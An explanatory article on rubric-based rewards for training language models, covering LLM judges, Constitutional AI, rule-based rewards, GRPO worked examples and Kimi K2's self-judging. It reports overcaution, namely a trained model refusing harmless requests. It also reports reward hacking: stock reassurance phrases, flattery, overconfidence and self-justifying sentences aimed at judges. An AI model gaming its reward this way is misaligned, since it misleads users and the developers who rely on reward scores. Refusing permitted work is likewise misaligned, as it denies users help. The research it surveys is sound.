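# Rubric-based rewards for tasks without checkable answers, and their effects on flattery and confidence in language models

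## Why some tasks need a judged reward

Rubric-based rewards are used to train language models on tasks whose results no program can check, such as giving advice or writing a story. Someone first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good response should contain and avoid. A language model acting as judge grades each response against the rubric. The grade becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns to do more of whatever scored well. The term "rubric" comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and requires that the criteria be explicit, organised, independent of one another and open to repeated checking.

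Judged rewards have let developers extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming to ordinary conversation. As a result, the wording of a rubric and the preferences of a judge now influence how readily a model flatters people and how confident it sounds.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it, and to answer questions by imitating example conversations. Developers call the model at this stage the policy.

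During training, the model, called the policy, writes several responses to each of thousands of prepared prompts. The responses differ because the model picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. Each response then receives a numerical reward. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A common version of the method compares each reward with their average, which is 0.5. The update then makes the 0.9 response much more likely in future, the 0.6 response slightly more likely, and the other two less likely.

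Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the aim of this training as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and E is the average over the responses that the policy produces. The second term is a penalty, in which KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the penalty's strength. Developers add the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a policy trained to maximize it without the penalty tends to produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

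The reward usually applies to the whole response. If a response opens with a compliment, then gives good advice and earns 0.9, training makes both the compliment and the advice more likely. Training can reinforce the advice without the compliment only by comparing many responses, some with compliments and some without, and only if compliments themselves don't affect the reward.

### Three ways to grade one answer

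The source of the number therefore matters a lot. For example, a user might write, "My sister wants to borrow $6,000 from me to open a café. She'd pay 4% interest, compounded yearly. What would she owe me after three years, and should I lend it?"

One source of reward is human preference. Developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response a single score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these scores as the reward, and it can handle the user's whole message, including the question about lending.

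A reward model gives a score without reasons. If it gives one answer about the loan 1.7 and another 0.9, nobody can tell from the scores whether the first scored higher for better advice, greater length or a warmer tone. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that reward models can learn to favor length and formatting. Publishing the human labels would not help much, because there are typically tens of thousands of them and "no one can feasibly understand or summarize" their combined effect, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI*.

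In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked experienced annotators to rate responses to safe and unsafe requests, then trained a model on the ratings. The model refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. For harmless requests, too few of the comparisons included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data. The team had not asked for this behaviour in the annotators' instructions, and noticed the problem only after the reinforcement learning had finished.

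A second source of reward is a program that checks the answer. This works well for the first half of the user's question, where $6,000 grows to $6,749.18 after three years at 4%. The program finds the figure in the response, compares it with the stored answer and returns 1 or 0. Such rewards, called verifiable rewards, are harder to exploit than a reward model's score, and Wolfe credits them with much of the recent progress in models that reason at length.

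The second half of the question has no single correct answer to store. Whether to lend depends on how much the user can afford to lose, how sound the café plan is and how well the two sisters get along, and two responses with opposite recommendations might both be good. A developer could write one model answer and measure how many words a response shares with it, but Wolfe reports that older measures of this kind agree poorly with human preferences, since a good answer need not resemble the reference. Creative writing depends even more on judgment, because a program can check that a sonnet about the café has fourteen lines but can't tell whether anyone would want to read it.

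That leaves the judge. It receives the user's message, a response and a rubric, which for this question might include:

- gives the correct sum after three years;
- addresses whether the user could bear to lose the money;
- suggests putting the terms in writing;
- does not praise the plan without grounds.

The judge marks the response on each criterion in the rubric, and a rule turns the marks into a reward. A person can read the rubric, dispute it, change one line, and see which criterion a low-scoring response failed, which isn't possible when a reward model gives only a single score such as 0.9.

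An AI judge is also cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

The judge is itself a model with known biases. Wolfe notes that judges tend to favour longer responses and responses they wrote themselves, and that they grade badly on problems they cannot solve. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. This difference matters for training because random errors partly cancel over thousands of responses, while consistent errors don't, so the policy can learn them.

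### From general principles to prompt-specific rubrics

Developers have used written standards to guide AI judges since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a model to decline harmful requests without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 general principles, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers. A feedback model then compared pairs of responses, using one randomly chosen principle to pick the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

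In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback alone. But the principles influenced the policy only indirectly. They guided the labels used to train a preference model, which then gave each response a single score. People could read the principles but couldn't tell from the score how a particular response had been graded.

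Mu and colleagues removed that intermediate step for safety behaviour. They also objected that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI to decide what harm is. Their Rule-Based Rewards break a policy on unsafe requests into small yes-or-no propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology, or that it uses judgmental language about the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates goes straight into the reward:

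total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a number that the grader derives from the response, in most cases the probability that one proposition is true. The researchers fitted the weights w so that ideal responses would rank above flawed ones, which took a few minutes on a laptop. The same few propositions can be combined in different ways to reward opposite behaviours. For example, "the response refuses" counts in favour of an answer when the request is dangerous and against it when the request is harmless.

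The team compared three models on a score that combines avoiding unsafe content with not refusing harmless requests. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, the model trained on human safety labels 91.7, and a model with no safety data 95.8. The human-label model produced nothing unsafe, but it scored lower because it refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the rule-based model. The rule-based model's narrow lead over the model without safety data somewhat understates its advantage. On unsafe prompts from public chat logs, a separate moderation classifier passed 96% of the rule-based model's responses and only 74% of the other's. Members of the research team did the human grading, but they did not see which model had written each response.

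Mu and colleagues found that accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. They doubted that the method would carry over easily to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, where explicit rules are hard to define. They suggested using rules for narrow demands, such as avoiding slang, and human preference data for overall coherence.

In 2025, developers began writing a new rubric for each prompt instead of looking for one set of rules to cover every essay. Evaluation work had shown that this was possible. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Few training projects could pay for that, but by then language models could draft usable criteria. Lambert dates the shift to late 2024 and 2025, when the field was looking for ways to extend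 the success of verifiable rewards to prompts without a clearly checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompt-specific rubrics in medicine and science. The same year, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which judged its own outputs against written criteria during training.

The approach has since become part of mainstream practice. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though they caution that companies document these practices only in part. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides tasks much as the loan question suggests. Rules and test cases grade the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek has replaced conventional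 reward models with rubrics and trains the policy itself to act as judge.

### Flattery and certainty are separate faults

Any of these rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Bai and colleagues saw an early example when they trained their models for too long. The models began adding stock reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whether or not it made sense, evidently because the preference model scored the phrase highly.

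Sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them when the facts or the situation warrant a different response. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it calls the café a brilliant idea because the user sounds excited.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, as in "your sister will probably repay you". Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is more certainty than the model's accuracy or the evidence supports, such as "your sister will repay you in full" when the model knows nothing about the sister. Even with a hedge, "your sister will probably repay you" may claim too much. A hedge can also be unnecessary, as in "the total is probably about $6,749" when the total comes from simple arithmetic.

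Judges can also be badly calibrated. In the Constitutional AI experiments, the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it chose between two responses directly. When it reasoned step by step first, it settled on one response and its probabilities went close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting them to 40–60%. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

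A response can show flattery without unwarranted certainty, or the reverse, as the loan question shows. The two often occur together, so it is easy to treat them as one problem.

| | Certainty fits the evidence | Certainty exceeds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No flattery** | "I can't tell whether the café will last. Lend only what you could afford to lose." | "Don't do it. You will never see that money again." |
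| **Flattery** | "What a generous sister you are! Whether she can repay you is hard to say." | "What a brilliant plan! You'll certainly get your money back." |

The two faults also require different tests. A researcher can test for sycophancy by changing the opinion the user expresses and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Testing for overconfidence requires comparing the model's stated certainty with how often its answers are right, which need not involve the user's opinion.

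Sycophancy may itself be more than one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that undue agreement and undue praise correspond to distinct directions in the internal representations of several language models. They could strengthen or suppress either one without affecting the other. Certainty was not among the behaviours they separated, so the case for distinguishing it from flattery rests on the definitions and on examples like those in the table.

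Sycophancy can also make a model express too little confidence. Lambert lists self-doubt and excessive apology, alongside sycophancy, among the ways early chat models pandered to users. Suppose a model correctly answers $6,749.18, and the user, who forgot to compound the interest, insists on $6,720. If the model replies "you may well be right", it has hedged to please the user. A criterion that penalises hedging would penalise this reply, but also the honest "I can't tell" in the table.

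## From written criteria to a reward

A rubric for the question about the sister's loan could come from a financial adviser, a language model, or a language model that has read an adviser's answer. Someone must then decide how much each criterion counts, how the judge should apply it, and how to combine the judge's verdicts into one number. These decisions can change which of two responses scores higher.

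### Who writes the criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known rubric collection written by experts. Physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches on Google. Each conversation has its own criteria, about ten on average, which cover clinical accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and compliance with instructions. A judge model checks responses against these criteria.

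One HealthBench subset uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care. Another contains 1,000 hard conversations on which the frontier models of the time scored below 32%. Averages on the full test can hide dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that frontier models doubled their average score within a year, while their worst-case performance remained about a third lower. The benchmark is still in use, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists it among the tests for GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026.

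For training, developers usually have a language model write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for rubrics of this kind:

- The rubric should rest on expert guidance. In practice the writing model sees a reference answer, from a human expert or a stronger model, and takes the key facts and conclusions from it.
- It should cover several sides of quality, including common mistakes, which the team calls pitfalls.
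- Each criterion should have a weight that reflects its importance. The labels are essential, important, optional and pitfall.
- A judge should be able to assess each criterion alone, without outside knowledge.

One question in their medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. The writing model turned this into seven criteria. Applying the formula earns 5 points, recommending about 150 mEq earns 5, and explaining why the first dose is partial earns 4. A response loses 1 point if it gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

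A judge with no medical knowledge can apply these criteria, which is the purpose of the fourth requirement. But that judge can't tell whether 150 mEq is the right dose, so an error in the reference answer would carry over to the reward.

The writing model can also add errors of its own. A chemistry question in the science data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid and doesn't mention them, but the rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers could change solubility. A response that confidently explains their effect earns those points, while one that points out that there is no such word risks losing them.

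### General and prompt-specific rubrics

For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues applied a general rubric to every prompt. Its four criteria were that the response contains no factual errors, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. Developers can also derive general criteria from a company's statement of how its model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

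A prompt-specific rubric replaces a general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" with one such as "states that she would owe $6,749.18". The judge then only has to find the figure in the response instead of working it out. Shan and Shao describe general principles as a prior distribution over possible criteria, which the prompt narrows to the criteria that matter for it.

In tests of how well rubrics measure response quality, specific rubrics do better than general ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that those written for the individual query were best at ranking a good response above a deliberately poor one. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated a tailored rubric and a fixed one for each of 240 question-and-answer pairs on a five-point scale. The tailored rubrics scored higher for relevance (3.97 against 3.33) and coverage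 (4.24 against 4.03), with slightly fewer criteria. The larger gain was in relevance, so tailoring seems mainly to remove criteria that don't apply.

General criteria still have the advantage of covering mistakes that the model writing the rubric did not predict. For example, "contains no factual errors" covers any factual error the judge can detect. Some developers therefore add a few general criteria to every specific rubric.

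### Scoring items, whole responses or pairs

Gunjal and colleagues call it explicit aggregation when the judge marks each criterion yes or no and a formula adds up the marks. They call it implicit aggregation when the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1.

Marking items separately guards against the halo effect, in which a judge who likes the tone of a response becomes lenient about its facts. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, have the judge grade each criterion in a separate call. With 16 responses to a prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, as in the Gunjal data, this takes 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for overall scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compromises by using one call to get a separate verdict on every criterion.

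Yes-or-no verdicts also seem easier to get right than grades. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness. Its grades were usually within one step of the label. Because the test included only one yes-or-no criterion, the gap may be due as much to what was being judged as to the scale.

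Judges still disagree when they mark each criterion separately, and the choice of judge affects the reward more when the criteria require more judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 expert criteria to the output of three research systems. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth.

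An overall score lets the judge weigh the criteria differently for each response, which a fixed formula can't do, but nobody can see how the judge weighed them. Overall scores also tend to cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judges often give most responses the same grade, and when all the responses in a group have the same score, there is no way to tell from the scores which one to reinforce.

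Both methods grade one response at a time. A judge can instead compare two responses and pick the better one, as the feedback model did in Constitutional AI. Comparison helps with small differences, since it is often easier to say which of two poems is better than to score either one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt the criteria to each pair of responses, and keep a few checks on single responses for hard constraints.

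A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, and comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 calls. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline method that needs fewer calls. The method compares each new response with one from the model before training, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. But once the policy wins nearly every comparison, almost all its responses earn 1 and the reward stops distinguishing between them.

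### A worked example

When the judge marks items separately, a formula has to combine the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give positive weights to things a response should do and negative weights to things it should avoid. Their reward is

R = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

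The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it is on the same scale for long and short rubrics. Suppose the rubric for the loan question has three positive criteria and one negative, whose absolute weights add up to 14. The policy writes four responses, A to D.

| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that she would owe $6,749.18 | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Discusses whether the user could bear to lose the money | +3 | yes | yes | no | no |
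| Suggests putting the terms in writing | +2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Makes an unsupported claim about the sister or the café | −4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Reward | | 12/14 | 10/14 | 9/14 | 4/14 |

Response A earns 5 + 3 points for the criteria it meets and 4 for avoiding the unsupported claim. Response B is the most complete, but it does not earn the 4 points because it adds that the sister "will certainly repay you in full". Response C gives only the correct sum. Response D says only that money and family are a difficult mix, but it still earns 4/14 because a response that says almost nothing makes no unsupported claims.

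#### From rewards to updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the full name of the method that compares each reward with the average for its prompt. *OR Else* (2026) traces it to *DeepSeekMath*, an earlier report from DeepSeek. Older methods train a second network to predict how well a response should score, which GRPO doesn't need. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

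advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four rewards are about 0.857, 0.714, 0.643 and 0.286, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.211. The advantages are therefore about 1.10 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.08 for C and −1.61 for D. The standard deviation here follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared differences by the number of responses, in this case four. *MatrixReward* (2026) divides by one less than that number, which would give advantages of 0.95, 0.37, 0.07 and −1.40, in the same order and proportions.

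B's advantage is positive, so training also reinforces "will certainly repay you in full", though less strongly than anything in A. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that limit each update. In a response with a positive advantage, the update stops reinforcing a word once its probability is 28% higher than when the policy wrote the response.

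Dividing by the spread means only differences within the group count. If all four responses score 0.7, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal. If three score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, larger than A's. One doubtful verdict on a minor criterion can therefore move the policy as much as a real difference in quality. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) addresses this by calculating an advantage for each criterion separately and leaving out criteria on which the judge is unreliable or the responses barely differ.

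#### What happens without the penalty

Without the negative criterion, the remaining weights add up to 10, and the rewards become 8/10 for A, 10/10 for B, 5/10 for C and 0 for D, so B overtakes A. The advantages become about 0.60 for A, 1.13 for B, −0.20 for C and −1.53 for D. Although the judge made no mistake in either case, training now pushes hardest towards the response that promises full repayment, and the short, correct answer C goes from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged.

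Keeping the criterion puts A ahead only if the penalty is larger than 2 points, because B meets a 2-point criterion that A misses. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to their writing models allowed pitfalls a weight of only −1 or −2. Here, −1 would put B ahead and −2 would produce a tie. Equal weights, which Mei and colleagues use, would also produce a tie, because each response satisfies three of the four criteria.

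Gunjal and colleagues replaced the written weights with fixed ones when they summed the items during training. In the published version, the fixed weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If the three positive criteria in the example count as essential, important and optional, A again scores higher, with 2.6 points to 2.0.

Researchers also differ over the denominator. *RAR^2* (2026) subtracts penalties in the numerator and divides by the positive weights alone, so the four responses earn 8/10, 6/10, 5/10 and 0. GRPO produces exactly the same advantages as before, even though these rewards look harsher on B and D, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The choice matters when developers raise negative rewards to zero, as the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. A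 response as empty as D that also promised repayment would then earn 0, the same as D, so the reward would not steer the model away from making the promise.

With any weighted sum, easy points can offset a serious failure, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as an opportunity for reward hacking. One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of zero. If avoiding unsupported claims were essential in the loan rubric, B's score would drop from 10/14 to 0. But a weak policy may fail an essential criterion in every response to a hard prompt. All the rewards are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

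### Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested these methods by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The team varied only how the judge arrived at the reward. In the simplest baseline, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without guidance. In a stronger baseline, it also saw the reference answer. The rubric methods used either the four general criteria or prompt-specific ones, with item-by-item or overall scoring.

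They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues obtained these scores in the version published in 2026, in per cent:

| Model or reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version | 22.7 | 35.0 |
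| Overall score, no guidance | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Overall score, judge sees the reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| General rubric, items summed | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, items summed | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, overall score | 31.2 | 37.6 |

Prompt-specific rubrics with an overall score did best on both tests. The team attributes this to a judge's ability to balance the criteria to suit each prompt better than fixed weights can. The margin over summed items was only 1.5 points on HealthBench and 0.7 on GPQA-Diamond. In the first version of the paper, the standard deviation across four GPQA-Diamond runs reached 5 points for one summed-item model, so the GPQA-Diamond result is weak evidence about which aggregation is better.

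In their abstract, Gunjal and colleagues report improvements over unguided scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The HealthBench scores in the table show a 22% improvement (31.2 against 25.5), so the 31% figure presumably comes from another comparison. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics. The improvement was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't grade with rubrics.

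The general rubric did worse than no rubric, possibly because many responses pass or fail the same broad criteria, which gives GRPO few differences to learn from. The size of the gap is uncertain, because in the paper's first version the general rubric scored 24.7% on a subset of HealthBench, about the same as unguided scoring.

Other experiments on HealthBench prompts varied the rubric's contents. Policies trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%, and those trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubric raised the score to 38.8%, while removing only the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. The pitfalls result seems to conflict with the worked example, where deleting one negative criterion changed the winner. The team suggests that a model writing pitfalls has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. If no response contains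 a mistake, the penalty for it adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO cancels it out.

Who wrote the rubric mattered somewhat more. Training on rubrics written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave a score of 35.9% when o3-mini had a reference answer and 32.4% when it didn't. Among models writing without a reference, GPT-4o's rubrics did best, at 34.2%. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, so o3-mini with a reference answer did at least as well as people. Training the model to imitate the expert answers, with no reinforcement learning, gave only 20.4%.

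Rubrics helped most when the judge was a weak model. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 25.3% and 27.9%. But the gain didn't shrink steadily as judges got stronger, since rubrics added almost nothing with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

### Newer ways to generate rubrics

Later research is less encouraging about criteria written by models. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to decide which of two responses was better. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, it was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the generated ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop for both human and model judges suggests that the criteria are the main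 problem. In one case, the generated rubric put literal compliance with the request above safety, and the judge accepted a response that broke the safety policy.

This result need not contradict the finding that o3-mini's rubrics trained a policy as well as human ones did. o3-mini had a reference answer, which provided much of what a good rubric needs. The tests also differ, and a rubric that often fails to distinguish between two particular responses may still improve a policy over thousands of prompts.

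A reference answer can bias the rubric generated from it. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote sections of research papers, and judges compared them with the human researchers' own sections. Rubrics favoured the human section more strongly when they were generated with it in view. Such a rubric may capture what makes the human section better, but it may also reward incidental resemblance, so an equally good section with a different argument could lose points.

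Comparing several responses gives the model that writes the criteria more information than a single reference does. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show the model a preferred response and a rejected one, and ask for criteria that explain the difference. They separate hard rules, such as a word limit, from broader principles of quality. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues for comparing responses that are already very good, since a policy late in training produces few bad ones. For the loan question, "gives the correct sum" would separate responses early in training. Once every response has the sum right, only subtler criteria can distinguish the responses and so improve the policy further.

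Other projects bring in outside knowledge. RubricRAG retrieves rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions and uses them as examples for writing a new one. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues let the judge consult source material that the policy never sees. Rubric collections have also grown. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, and its rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria. However, about nine in ten criteria in the collection reward the presence of something, and few penalise errors.

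Mei and colleagues treat writing a rubric as a research task. A model first searches the web over several rounds for facts, structural requirements and common mistakes that bear on the prompt, without trying to write the answer. It then condenses its notes into short criteria, for example that a response should cover at least two efficient versions of a technique, or should not make a particular false claim about its speed.

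An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with rubrics that GPT-5 researched in this way scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, two tests of research answers, beating the best baseline by 3.8 and 3.2 points. Mei and colleagues used 1,000 training prompts for the reinforcement learning, while the baselines used between 16,000 and 90,000 examples, and they attribute the results to the quality of the rubrics. Several baselines started from different models, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics. A better comparison is among the policies that the team trained from the same starting point. Of these, the policy trained with GPT-5's rubrics had the best coverage on research tasks, and the one trained with Gemini's had the most even results. The policy that researched its own rubrics had the best overall performance after three rounds.

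## How Kimi K2 judged its own answers

Moonshot AI used Kimi K2 both to write responses and to judge them, whereas most of the training projects described so far used a separate model as the judge. K2 has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot released its weights in July 2025. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared its own responses with one another, and the results became the reward. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the procedure and prints five of the judging criteria in an appendix.

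### From preference data to a ranking

Moonshot first trained K2 to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model imitates example responses, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. K2 could therefore act as a critic from the start of reinforcement learning. It probably also learned the preferences of whoever labelled the data, including any preference for long answers or compliments.

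During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt. It then acted as the critic, using the criteria to compare the responses in pairs, and the resulting ranking determined the rewards. Moonshot also kept training the critic during this stage on tasks with checkable answers.

Moonshot set a maximum response length for each type of task and penalised longer responses. This limits how far the policy can improve its results in comparisons just by writing more. For creative writing and complex reasoning, Moonshot also began training with a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, and lowered it over time. The critic therefore compared more varied responses early in training.

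### What the criteria reward and forbid

The critic used core, prescriptive and human-annotated criteria. Moonshot describes the three core criteria as the fundamental values of its assistant.

The clarity and relevance criterion favours brief responses that fully address what the user wants. It discourages unnecessary detail, as well as long lists unless the task needs them. When the user expects a choice, the response should give one clear answer. The criterion is probably meant to counter padding, which AI judges tend to reward. For the question about the sister's loan, a list of twelve considerations with no recommendation would score badly.

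The conversational fluency and engagement criterion favors responses that keep the conversation coherent, offer relevant observations, ask follow-up questions sparingly and suit their tone to the situation. It also favors handling hypothetical and personal questions gracefully. If a user asks, "What would you do if she were your sister?", replying that language models don't have sisters would be accurate but would do badly on this criterion.

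The "objective and grounded interaction" criterion discourages flattery and metacommentary. Flattery is unwarranted praise of the user or what they wrote. Metacommentary is discussing the question instead of answering it, for example by remarking that the user has combined arithmetic with family matters in an unusual way. Moonshot wants responses to be respectful but neutral.

These values can conflict. A sentence about how awkward it is to refuse a sister might count as sympathy under the engagement criterion and as unnecessary detail under the clarity criterion. Moonshot gives no numerical weights for such cases, so it leaves the weighting to the critic.

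The prescriptive criteria are prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking, and the appendix lists two. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", which a judge can check by reading the first sentence. Compliments later in the response still fall under the core criterion on flattery.

The other rule prohibits explicit justification, which is any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it met the user's request. It would prohibit "This answer gives you everything you need to decide" but allow "The figures come first, then the advice," because a response may describe its own contents. Self-justification does little for the user but can sway a judge who is looking for the qualities being claimed.

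The printed wording of the prescriptive rules may be incomplete. In a list of limitations, Moonshot writes that they also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the two printed rules mentions these. Either the critic had further instructions, or it applied the rule on self-justification broadly. Moonshot also warns in the list that the criteria may favour answers that sound confident.

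The appendix does not include the human-annotated criteria. Moonshot's data team wrote them for specific kinds of instruction, so they may resemble the prompt-specific rubrics of other projects. They could matter a great deal, because the published criteria are mostly about how a response is expressed. Moonshot lists creativity, factuality and safety among the aims of the method, but none of the five published criteria refers to originality, factual accuracy or harm. These criteria also penalise undue praise but not another form of sycophancy, agreeing with a user who is wrong. The critic could therefore penalise a false claim in a well-written response only through the unpublished criteria or its own judgment.

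Although Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, K2 as critic "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors", which presumably means the preferences it had acquired earlier in training. Some flexibility is useful. For example, if a user asks, "Was that a good question to put to my interviewer?", the most direct honest reply may be "Yes, it was a good question", which arguably breaks the letter of the rule against opening praise. But it also means people can't predict the critic's verdict from the criteria alone.

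### An illustration with four responses

Suppose K2 writes four responses to the loan question. The responses and verdicts here are invented to show how a ranking might work.

- P gives the correct sum, advises lending only what the user could afford to lose, and stops.
- Q gives the same advice but opens with "What a thoughtful question!"
- R gives the same advice and adds "This answer gives you everything you need to decide."
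- S lists twelve considerations and makes no recommendation.

Four responses make six pairs. A critic that treats the prohibitions as one consideration among several might decide them like this:

| Pair | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P | Q opens with praise |
| P and R | P | R justifies itself |
| P and S | P | S gives no clear answer |
| Q and R | R | Q breaks the core criterion on flattery as well as a prohibition |
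| Q and S | Q | S gives no clear answer |
| R and S | R | S gives no clear answer |

P wins three comparisons, R two, Q one and S none. If the critic treats the prohibitions as mandatory, S beats both Q and R because it contains neither praise nor self-justification. The order becomes P, S, R, Q, which puts a long, indecisive list above good advice with one superfluous sentence. How the critic weighs the criteria can therefore affect the ranking as much as how the criteria are worded.

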